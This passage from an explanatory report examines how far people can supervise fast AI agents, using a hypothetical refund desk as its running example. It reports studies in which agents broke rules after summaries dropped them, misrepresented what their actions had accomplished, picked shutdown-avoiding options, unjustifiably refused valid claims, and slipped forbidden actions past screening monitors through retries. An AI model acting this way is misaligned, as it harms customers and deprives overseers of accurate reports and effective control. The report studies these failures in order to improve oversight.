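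On this definition, the refund supervisor's control depends on whether customers get fair treatment and the backlog disappears. If her ten agents achieve that every week, they have increased her control, because she could not handle 9,600 requests a day herself. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. The supervisor, for example, no longer chooses the order of the requests but still decides what the refund desk is for.

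Laurynas Adomaitis, an AI researcher at the Swedish research institute RISE, defends a similar view. He writes that people easily feel they have lost control when they cannot follow every decision, but that a leader who can't read every email in an organisation still makes decisions from patterns, signals and experience. He uses the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's term "absorbed coping" for this ability to act skilfully without first analysing every detail, and calls it "another form of control".

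This view gives a good reason not to count every open choice as a loss of control. A manager does not lose control of her department when a clerk decides which letter to answer first. If she did, every large organisation would be out of control by definition. A person may give an instruction that leaves 531,441 courses of action open because she is content with any of them. Even the question of what would have happened if she had wanted something else can apply to her overall goal. If the agents would have pursued a different goal had she set one, the result depended on her in the way that matters.

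Compliance alone does not give a supervisor this kind of control. According to Chin and colleagues, a person in control must be able to keep setting and changing goals. She also needs a working cycle of observing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate systems whose goals are sufficiently aligned with hers. An agent can follow every rule while its supervisor sees nothing and cannot change its goal. Adomaitis also asks for signals good enough to act on, and he finds that today's tools provide them poorly. He notes that a person running seven agents in seven text windows cannot really see what they are doing.

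The comparison with a manager also assumes that the instruction captures what she wants. Chin and colleagues accept that goals can be vague and that people may never state them, as with the research leader's commitment to mentoring. Delegation preserves control when the open choices don't affect the supervisor's goals, or when she would notice in time if they did. Otherwise, she loses control at the higher level too.

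### People who feel that AI gives them agency

Some people report that AI makes them feel more capable of directing their lives. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. The initial recruits used a chatbot every day, and some brought a friend or relative to an interview. The researchers collected video diaries, interviewed people at home or at work, and asked how they thought AI had changed them over time.

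The most common experience was feeling more able to shape one's present and future. A parent in Singapore who used AI to learn about their son's autism no longer felt "out of control" when dealing with specialists. An American business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly reported that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt AI had raised her from 60 per cent of her potential to more than 80. People with unpredictable lives tended to report the largest gains, while some confident people with stable lives reported none.

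Beacock and colleagues use "agency" for a general sense of capacity, which they distinguish from the feeling of controlling particular actions. Their findings therefore don't contradict the experiments in which people felt less agency over what a computer did for them.

Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains could be illusory, or could consist of more confidence without new skills or material benefits. Several participants feared that they were losing abilities, and few felt any more able to influence institutions. The sample also favours people with good experiences, since those who felt worse with a chatbot were less likely to use one daily. Google funded the research and employs several of the researchers. Most importantly for supervisors, participants mainly used chatbots rather than agents, so they still made the decisions that an agent would have made for them.

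### Telling an accurate feeling from a mistaken one

A supervisor who says she has lost control may be right that she has little influence, like the participants who watched recordings of Operator. She may also have plenty of influence but not feel it, like the depot manager, and her complaint would sound the same.

To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out what would have happened if the supervisor had wanted something else. The direct way is to ask her, at random moments in an ordinary working day, to get a particular pending refund paid by card instead of by voucher, and to count how often she succeeds before the money leaves. If she succeeds in 36 of 40 attempts and still reports very little control, she underestimates her influence over such decisions, whereas if she succeeds in only 4, her report is accurate. The requests must concern decisions that she would not otherwise have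 been looking at, or the test would leave out the difficulty of reaching them in time.

The researcher should also ask about each level separately. A supervisor might be able to change the refund policy within a minute but almost never intervene in an individual refund, so a single question about "control" could get a low answer that is accurate for individual refunds but not for the policy. It would also help to record which option she prefers for a sample of the open choices before she sees what the agent did. If she has no preference about most of them and the agent matches her preferences on the rest, she lost little by leaving the choices to it, however she feels about them.

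To test what the sense of control responds to, a second experiment would give some supervisors an override that works and others one that usually arrives too late. Both groups would see identical screens, with no immediate sign of whether a change took effect. If they report equal control, the feeling depends on how the controls look. The researcher would then show each supervisor her success rate. If their ratings of control then moved towards that rate, this would suggest that they had lacked information, and that practice with the controls could correct a mistaken feeling.

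Some supervisors might still feel a loss after learning that their override works nearly every time. A mistaken belief about their influence would be a poor explanation, since they would know how much they have. They might lack the immediate feeling of agency that comes from acting, or they might value making the decision, as most participants in the delegation experiment did. To tell which, a researcher could let them make some of the choices and have the agent carry them out. If the sense of loss went away, they had missed deciding, and if it remained, they had probably missed doing the work.

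## What happens when the model is called repeatedly out of sight

When one of the refund agents refuses a claim for a cracked kettle, the supervisor sees a single line on her screen. The harness may have called the model eleven times to produce it. In one possible sequence, the first call reads the claim, the second requests the order record, and the third repeats that request because the harness could not parse the answer. The agent then starts another agent to examine the customer's photograph, which takes three calls. Four more calls each write a version of the reply, and a last call picks one.

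Each call is an elicitation, meaning it makes the model produce a decision or other output. The supervisor in this example faces hidden repeated elicitation, because the harness and the second agent make many calls she does not see. The agent loop alone can make hundreds of calls in one turn. Retries, sub-agents (agents that another agent starts) and discarded attempts add more, and scheduled runs start at a set time whether or not anyone is there. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that developers increasingly place models in long-running, largely automated workflows of this kind.

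The harness often stores a record of these calls, but a supervisor whose agents make 9,600 decisions a day has no time to read the eleven calls behind each decision.

### Every call is a fresh draw

A language model produces text one piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same claim can get a refusal in one call and a refund in the next. Developers can make the software always pick the most probable piece, which removes most of this variation for identical inputs. But customers rarely send identical claims, and a small difference in wording can change the model's answer.

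*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines an input's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. If a claim leads the model to approve a refund above the shop's limit in 3 of every 1,000 calls, its elicitation probability for that behaviour is 0.003.

Suppose call number i has elicitation probability pᵢ. It then goes well with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the calls are independent, the chance that all n of them go well is the product of these terms, so the chance of at least one unwanted output is

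1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If the ten refund agents make only one call per decision, they make 9,600 calls a day. If each call has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unwanted output, the chance of at least one in a day is 1 − 0.999999⁹⁶⁰⁰, or about 1%. Over 250 working days the agents make 2.4 million calls, and the chance rises to about 91%.

| Elicitation probability of each call | Chance of at least one unwanted output in a day | Chance in 250 days | Average number in 250 days |
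|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 2.4% | 0.024 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 21% | 0.24 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 91% | 2.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | Almost 100% | 24 |

If all eleven calls behind each decision carried the one-in-a-million risk, the daily chance would be about 10% instead of 1%. How much this matters depends on the behaviour, because deleting a customer database even once in 2.4 million outputs is serious, while sending one clumsy email is trivial.

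A developer who tested the model on 1,000 claims before release would have had a 0.1% chance of seeing the behaviour. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of inputs, while deployed models process billions a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events that are almost impossible to observe in testing will happen often enough to matter in public use.

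### A few inputs carry much of the risk

Elicitation probability varies across real inputs. Jones and colleagues found that it is small but nonzero for many inputs, even when the model refuses nearly every time, and that much of the risk often comes from the few inputs with the highest probabilities. Suppose 9,999 refund claims each have a probability of one in a million, and one oddly worded claim has a probability of one in ten. The odd claim then contributes about ten times as much risk as all the others together.

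The worst input also gets worse as the number of inputs grows. A shop that handles 100 claims will probably meet the one-in-100 kind, while one that handles 100,000 will probably also meet the one-in-100,000 kind. Jones and colleagues use this growth to forecast behaviour that has not yet appeared in a small test.

Jones and colleagues first estimate the elicitation probability p of each input in the test. They either compute it from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular output, or sample many outputs and count those that show the behaviour. They then convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect that log S(ψ) = aψ + b among the highest scores, where S(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ and the slope a is negative. They fit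 this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The worst of n inputs should score near the value that only one input in n exceeds, so setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same fraction, where p is the worst input's probability of producing the behaviour. In a test of 1,000 inputs, for example, the tenth-worst might have a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst 10⁻⁴, so −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 inputs will produce the behaviour about once in 460 calls, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who took one output from each of the 1,000 inputs would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

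Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts by making them from 100 to 1,000 inputs and comparing them with measurements on 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. In tests of whether models would give out dangerous information, the forecast for the worst input was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten.

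The same tests also show that risk need not be concentrated in a few inputs. The chance of at least one harmful output could be high even when no single input was likely to elicit one, because small risks add up over many calls.

### From forecasts to agents

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to that of agents. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for assistants with various jobs and personalities. Under these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions that offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the small test has raised that probability above one half. In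 those cases the advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the simpler method.

The instruction varied here, so a supervisor could happen to write one of the rare instructions that make misaligned choices likely, and that instruction would then apply to every call her agents make. But the model only chose between two described actions and never used a tool. Jones and colleagues caution that such answers may not reflect behaviour on more open-ended inputs.

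Their method has other limits. A line through ten points depends heavily on which inputs happened to be in the test. The largest deployments they simulated were at most a thousand times the size of the test, and they assumed that users would keep sending the same kinds of input. That assumption is less likely to hold for agents, because each output becomes part of the next input.

OpenAI researchers have since worked on making the inputs realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations from an earlier deployment, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each and have the new model write the next reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. However,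 *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) argues that the simulation loses resolution once events become rare enough. The two approaches could be combined, using real conversations as inputs and extrapolation to estimate behaviour too rare to count. More precise estimates for individual inputs would also help, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its estimates in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

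### When failures cluster

The formula for the probability of at least one unwanted output works if each call's probability is known and the calls are independent. Calls within one agent run share instructions, records and earlier outputs, so whatever raises the risk in one call often raises it in the next. Applying the formula to an average risk, as if the calls were independent, can then give a badly wrong answer.

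Suppose the refund agents work in runs of 100 calls. In 1% of runs, something goes wrong at the start and every call has a 0.1 probability of an unwanted output. In the other 99%, the probability is zero. Almost every bad run will produce at least one unwanted output (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ is above 99.99%), so about 1% of all runs are affected. The average risk per call is 0.001. If every call had that same risk, 9.5% of runs would be affected (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

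Both cases average 9.6 unwanted outputs a day over the 96 runs. If the risk were spread evenly, almost every day would have at least one, whereas if it were clustered, 38% of days would have none and a typical bad run would have about ten. With clustered risk, a supervisor could infer little about the next week from a quiet one and, after finding one bad decision, would have good reason to check the rest of that run.

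### Rules that drop out of a long run

A whole run can go wrong if the harness leaves out an instruction when it summarizes a long history. Every later call in that run may then lack the instruction.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five models through simulated office and technical work, such as sorting a mailbox, recovering a cloud service or handling a customer's refund. In some runs they replaced the history with a summary that kept the task but left out what the agent must not do. They also varied whether the simulation offered a forbidden action that would work. The agent could always do the task in a permitted way, and nobody tried to trick it.

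In the first six kinds of work, when a forbidden action was available, agents broke a rule in 55% of runs where the rule was missing and 9% of runs where it was in place. No violation was possible in runs without an available forbidden action. In ten further kinds of work, with added time pressure, the violation rate was 62% without the rules and 0% in 250 matching runs with them. In the refund scenario, one of these ten, agents made the forbidden money transfer in 12 of 25 runs after the summary had dropped the restriction.

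Agents often break rules they can no longer read, but shortening their history did no measurable harm as long as the summary kept the rules. Ying and colleagues tested this in four of the ten kinds of work. Agents committed violations in 0% of runs with the full history, 0% with a summary that kept the rules, and 87% with a summary that left them out.

The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often real summaries lose them. It does show why a supervisor might not notice such a loss, since the agent still pursues the task she set and the rule is still in the instruction she wrote. Ying and colleagues call the result loss of control. The agent failed to comply with what the operator had authorised, even though nothing in its remaining text forbade the action.

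### Attempts that never reach the screen

Some harnesses have the model try a task several times and keep one result. If each of five independent attempts has an elicitation probability of 0.1, the chance that at least one is unwanted is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The share of unwanted results the supervisor sees depends on how the harness chooses. If it picks at random, 10% of the results she sees are unwanted. A perfect checker that keeps a good attempt whenever there is one would reduce this to one in 100,000, since all five attempts would have to be unwanted.

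Selection can also make an unwanted output more common. Suppose a model unjustifiably refuses valid claims in 10% of calls, and the harness keeps whichever of the five attempts costs the shop least. It would keep a refusal if any of the five attempts produced one, so customers with valid claims would be refused 41% of the time.

Retries after a block have a similar effect. Suppose a screening model misses a forbidden action one time in ten. If the harness lets the agent try ten times and the checks are independent, the action has a 65% chance of getting through. Real checks of nearly identical actions are probably not independent, so the true figure could be lower, but the screen's success rate for a single attempt would still overstate how often it stops the action.

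A discarded attempt can also do harm. If the model only drafted text, discarding the draft is enough to prevent any effect on the customer. But an attempt that used tools may already have emailed the customer, changed the order or issued a voucher. The harness can prevent this by running each attempt on an isolated copy of the shop's systems and carrying out only the chosen one. Otherwise, the supervisor may see only a polite refusal when the customer has also received a voucher.

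### Asking the model how it would behave

Since nobody can read every call, a supervisor might ask an agent how it would handle a difficult claim, or whether it will follow the rules, which takes only one call. The answer is one more sampled output, produced from an input unlike any refund claim, so it may not match what the agent does with real claims. The model also has no record of its other runs unless the harness supplies one.

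*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well such answers predict behaviour. It measured 12 models in nine evaluations, recording, for example, how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when the user pushed back, and asked the models to predict these rates. The correlation between predicted and measured rates averaged 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. However, predictions of how "capable AI agents in general" would behave correlated with the measured rates just as well (0.28), so the answers seem to draw on general knowledge about AI assistants. For harmful behaviour, the models also predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

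Language models' descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour poorly in two studies, including one whose questions were written for language models. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to human personality questionnaires with their behaviour. Only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction known from people, about what chance would give. The questions could explain this result, because broad personality traits predict specific actions poorly even in people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote questions about habits particular to language models, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The models' answers still barely matched what human raters saw in their replies, with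 an average correlation of 0.09. The correlation was 0.40 for wordiness but −0.14 for caution, which matters more to a supervisor.

The best evidence for asking models how they will behave comes from Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a specific behaviour, then tested that behaviour in the same conversation. Across three tasks, the correlation between answers and behaviour averaged 0.40, about as high as in people. When the question and the test took place in separate calls, nine of the 11 models no longer showed a reliable positive correlation. Answers about honesty kept most of their predictive value, but answers about going along with the user's opinion lost all of it.

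Within a conversation, the model's answer may shape what it does next, much as an instruction would. This could help a supervisor with the agent she is talking to while the exchange remains in its context, but not with a sub-agent or scheduled run that starts without that exchange.

Promises to comply are no more reliable. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every agent said in every run that it was strongly committed to complying. Under pressure, agents based on three different models then broke the rules in 2.9%, 5.5% and 6.2% of runs. Because every agent had made the promise, nobody could use it to predict which runs would fail. A more specific question might have worked better, but the researchers did not try one.

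Even a realistic scenario may mislead if the model's role in it differs from its role in use. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Your LLM, Your Style* that models behaved differently when choosing for themselves, advising a user and carrying out a task. For a given model and trait, behaviour varied by an average of 23 percentage points between these settings. A model's advice on a refund claim is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle one.

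A supervisor can ask an agent afterwards what it did, but the answer may be wrong. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory trial in which 20 AI researchers worked for two weeks with agents that had email and long-term memory. The agents systematically misrepresented what their actions had accomplished. A supervisor who wants to know whether an agent sent the voucher should check the record of the tool call.

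### What the supervisor cannot learn

Hidden calls probably weaken a supervisor's sense of control. This is an inference from how the calls work, because none of the experiments described earlier on the sense of agency varied the number of hidden calls.

The refund supervisor cannot link her instruction to a particular decision. She told the agents to be fair to customers, but the call in which the model refused the kettle claim also included the shop's rules, the order record, another agent's report on the photograph and perhaps a summary of the morning's work. Any of these could have led to the refusal, and according to Wegner, each other possible cause she knows of weakens her sense that she caused it.

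She also can't tell how variable the agent is. Suppose the model would refuse this claim in 30% of calls and pay it in 70%. She sees the refusal, assumes the agent would always refuse, and rewrites her instruction. The agent pays the next similar claim, so her change seems to have worked, but there was a 70% chance it would have paid anyway. She may then believe she has influence she doesn't have. If the agent had refused the next claim too, she might have given up on a change that was helping.

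If an agent shows her only the best of five attempts, it looks more consistent than the model behind it. She may then feel more in control than she is and trust her instructions too much. To see the variation, she would need the harness to run the model on the same claim twenty times, with its tools disconnected, and show her every answer. If fourteen answers were refunds and six were refusals, she would know that her instruction had left the outcome to chance.

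## How decision speed limits the share a human can review

Even if the harness showed the refund supervisor everything her agents decided, she would not have time to check most of it. Her review coverage, the share of decisions she looks at, depends on how many she can check in an hour (her review capacity) and how many the agents make in that hour:

review coverage = review capacity ÷ decision rate, up to a maximum of 1.

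A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to check a decision can check 120 an hour. Her ten agents make 1,200 decisions in that time, so her coverage, the share of decisions she checks, is 10%, or 960 of the 9,600 made in an eight-hour day. To check them all, she would have to judge one every three seconds or hire nine colleagues. If the agents became twice as fast, her coverage would fall to 5% even if she worked just as hard. She will also miss some faults in the decisions she does check, which coverage does not measure.

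### Waiting for approval or falling behind

If the harness holds every decision until the supervisor approves it, her coverage rises to 100%, but the agents can act only as fast as she reads. Each agent spends 30 seconds on a decision and then waits four and a half minutes for her approval. It completes 12 decisions an hour instead of 120, so the ten agents take ten working days to do what they used to do in one. Checking a case properly also requires much of the reading needed to decide it, so the shop gains little from having agents.

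Alternatively, the agents act at once and she reviews their decisions afterwards. The backlog then grows by 1,080 decisions an hour and reaches 8,640 by the end of an eight-hour day. She would need nine working days to clear it, even if the agents stopped. If they carry on, the backlog reaches 43,200 by the end of the week. At some point she will probably stop trying to clear the backlog and check what she can, which leaves nine in ten decisions unread.

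### Why queues lengthen before capacity is reached

The shop could send her only some of the decisions, such as the largest refunds. A queue can still form when fewer than 120 an hour arrive, because real cases come in bursts and some take longer to check than others. The example has so far assumed that decisions arrive at even intervals and take equally long to check. She cannot save idle minutes for later, so she has only her spare capacity to work through a burst. If she normally gets 108 decisions an hour, she has room for 12 more, so ten extra decisions arriving together would take her 50 minutes to clear.

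In the simplest model of a random queue, the average wait before she starts on a decision is

wait = s × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ),

where s is the average time a check takes and ρ is the load, the share of her capacity in use. As the load approaches 1, her spare capacity (1 − ρ) approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The model assumes that decisions arrive independently, that checking times vary widely around their average, and that she takes cases in order. If every check took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply.

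Suppose the shop has five minutes to cancel a refund after an agent decides to pay it. The table gives long-run averages for a supervisor whose checks take 30 seconds on average.

| Decisions sent to her per hour | Load | Average wait | Reviews that finish too late to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 30 seconds | 0.7% |
| 96 | 80% | 2 minutes | 14% |
| 108 | 90% | 4.5 minutes | 37% |
| 114 | 95% | 9.5 minutes | 61% |

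Going from 96 to 114 decisions an hour adds less than a fifth to the reviewer's work but more than quadruples the share of late reviews. A single agent makes 120 decisions an hour. At that rate the queue never settles at a stable length, so she could not reliably keep up with even one agent unless it waited for her.

The assumption that cases arrive independently is also optimistic. Agents' failures often cluster, so one fault might make several agents refer cases to her at once, and the queue would be longest when she most needed to be quick.

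### Reviews that arrive too late

The five minutes in this example are the refund's time to effect, the interval between a decision and the moment when nobody can reverse its consequences. A later review might still lead the supervisor to rewrite an instruction, compensate a customer or check the rest of a bad run, but she no longer has effective control over the decision itself.

Her reading order therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the agents act at once on all 1,200 decisions an hour, and she starts with the oldest. Each decision waits 27 seconds longer than the one before it, so she reviews only the first eleven of the day within five minutes. If she always takes the newest decision instead, she reviews all 960 in time to change them. She reviews 10% of the day's decisions either way, but in the first case she could have changed only about 0.1% of them.

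A supervisor who reads the newest decisions first will probably never read the ones she passes over. This order also doesn't help with actions that take effect before she can check them. A customer may read an email within seconds, so she can control its content only by reviewing it before the agent sends it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trades it did not want while its staff tried to work out why. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, investigated and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

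Knight used software called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. To join a new trading programme, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new programme reused the setting that had once switched the old code on. The old code used to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted completed trades and did not test the old code again. When 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders to the exchanges even after it had filled them.

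In about 45 minutes, the router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. The refund supervisor would need over 33,000 hours to check that many decisions. But the staff could see that something was wrong without reading individual trades. Senior employees noticed a large volume of positions building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

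The account also held positions from several sources, so the staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. They looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and incoming orders then activated the old code on those servers too. Knight lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million for every minute the router ran.

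Knight's staff had noticed the problem but did not stop it in time. Disconnecting the router at once would probably have prevented most of the loss. But Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC found that the firm's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A supervisor's response time therefore includes noticing the problem, understanding it and choosing a remedy. The refund supervisor's 30 seconds cover only a routine check, and an unfamiliar failure would take her much longer.

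Knight also had a chance to catch the error before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half earlier, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the error. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight's router was not an AI agent, and it traded far beyond what customers had ordered, but a compliant agent working at that speed would leave its supervisor just as little time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of systems with several agents. The rule that Knight broke deals with this by requiring brokers to have controls that stop orders above preset limits before they reach the market. Knight paid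 $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under that rule.

### How many agents one person can look after

Robotics researchers have a measure for the number of robots one person can operate at once, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can leave it alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula as

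fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time,

which is the same as neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. If a warehouse robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, its operator can attend to nine others while it works, so the fan-out is ten.

A refund agent that needs approval for every decision works alone for 30 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of its supervisor's time, so one supervisor can run two such agents, a fan-out of two. To run ten, she must leave each one alone for four and a half minutes at a time, during which it makes nine decisions.

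In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood developed a version of the formula that uses the time a robot stays active, and tested it in experiments. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that people who assigned goals to simulated search robots gained little from having more than about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected that this number depended heavily on the task.

The basic formula leaves out waiting. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) lists two kinds: the time a vehicle queues while the operator deals with others, and the time the operator takes to notice and respond to a new situation. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including waits reduced the predicted number of simulated aircraft per operator by up to 67%, mainly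 because operators lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated system where operators handled only exceptions, delays in understanding the situation reduced the number by 36%. These cuts would reduce a fan-out of ten to about three and six, respectively.

A more basic limitation for supervisors of AI agents is that fan-out counts the agents whose performance stays acceptable, not how many of their decisions anyone has checked. If each refund agent needed only 30 seconds of attention every four hours, the fan-out would be 481, but each agent would make 480 decisions between visits. Making agents more reliable therefore raises fan-out but can lower the share of decisions a human reviews. Neglect time is also an average, so it is little help in anticipating the rare run that goes wrong a minute after the supervisor turns away.

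### How closely people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code. Half of all turns, measured from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, though this threshold later fell somewhat. People can easily watch a typical turn from start to finish, but few are likely to watch the longest ones throughout.

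Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

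This is plausible, but the data do not show how much people looked at. An interruption suggests that somebody was watching, but a user who did not interrupt may have been satisfied or may have left the room. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic did not ask people how much control they felt, so we cannot tell whether those who stopped approving actions felt more or less in control. During the study, the agent still asked for approval by default. Terminal sessions now start in auto mode, so people probably approve a smaller share of actions.

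Anthropic also looked at other companies' agents that use its models. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

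Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. When the user showed expert knowledge of the task, a prompt typically led to 3,200 words, compared with about 600 for novices, so the people best able to judge the output also had the most to read. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

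### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's records to examine review coverage among 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the product.

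Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold but its number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half. The share reviewed by AI software rose from about 19% to 84%.

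Going by these figures, people at the company reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The company started with something close to approval before action, and it could have kept that arrangement by letting pull requests wait. There were signs of a queue, as pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge or closure than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. But He and colleagues found that the company kept pace mostly by bypassing human reviewers, and late in the study it began letting software approve some changes.

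The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which suggests that less human review did not cause a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limits on its developers' use of coding tools, so other companies may see smaller gains in output and less pressure on reviewers.

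Public software projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. The share of pull requests with a formal human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Reviewers also looked at AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. This difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

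### If most decisions are trivial

A supervisor might reply that counting decisions makes her position look worse than it is, because most of what an agent does is trivial and nobody needs to check every file search. The more important measure is coverage by consequence, the share of the possible harm that lies in the decisions she reviews.

Suppose that 96 of the day's 9,600 refund decisions carry 90% of the money at risk. She can check all 96 in 48 minutes and spend the rest of the day on a random selection of the others. She will then have checked only 10% of the decisions but about 91% of the money. Anthropic's February study gives this objection some support, since only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible. If the same share of the refund agents' decisions were irreversible, she could check all of them, about 77 a day, in less than 40 minutes.

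For this to work, she has to know which decisions are important before she reads them. If she picks her 960 at random, she can expect to cover only 10% of the money. Software could flag the important decisions for her, but she would also have to read its false alarms. If it flagged all 96 important decisions and 5% of the rest, she would have 571 to read, which is manageable. If it flagged 10% of the rest, she would have 1,046, more than she can read in a day. It might also miss some of the important ones.

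Some developers already use AI to prioritise what they review. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of respondents used it to prioritise between changes and 13% to prioritise between pull requests. However, the results do not support the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume.

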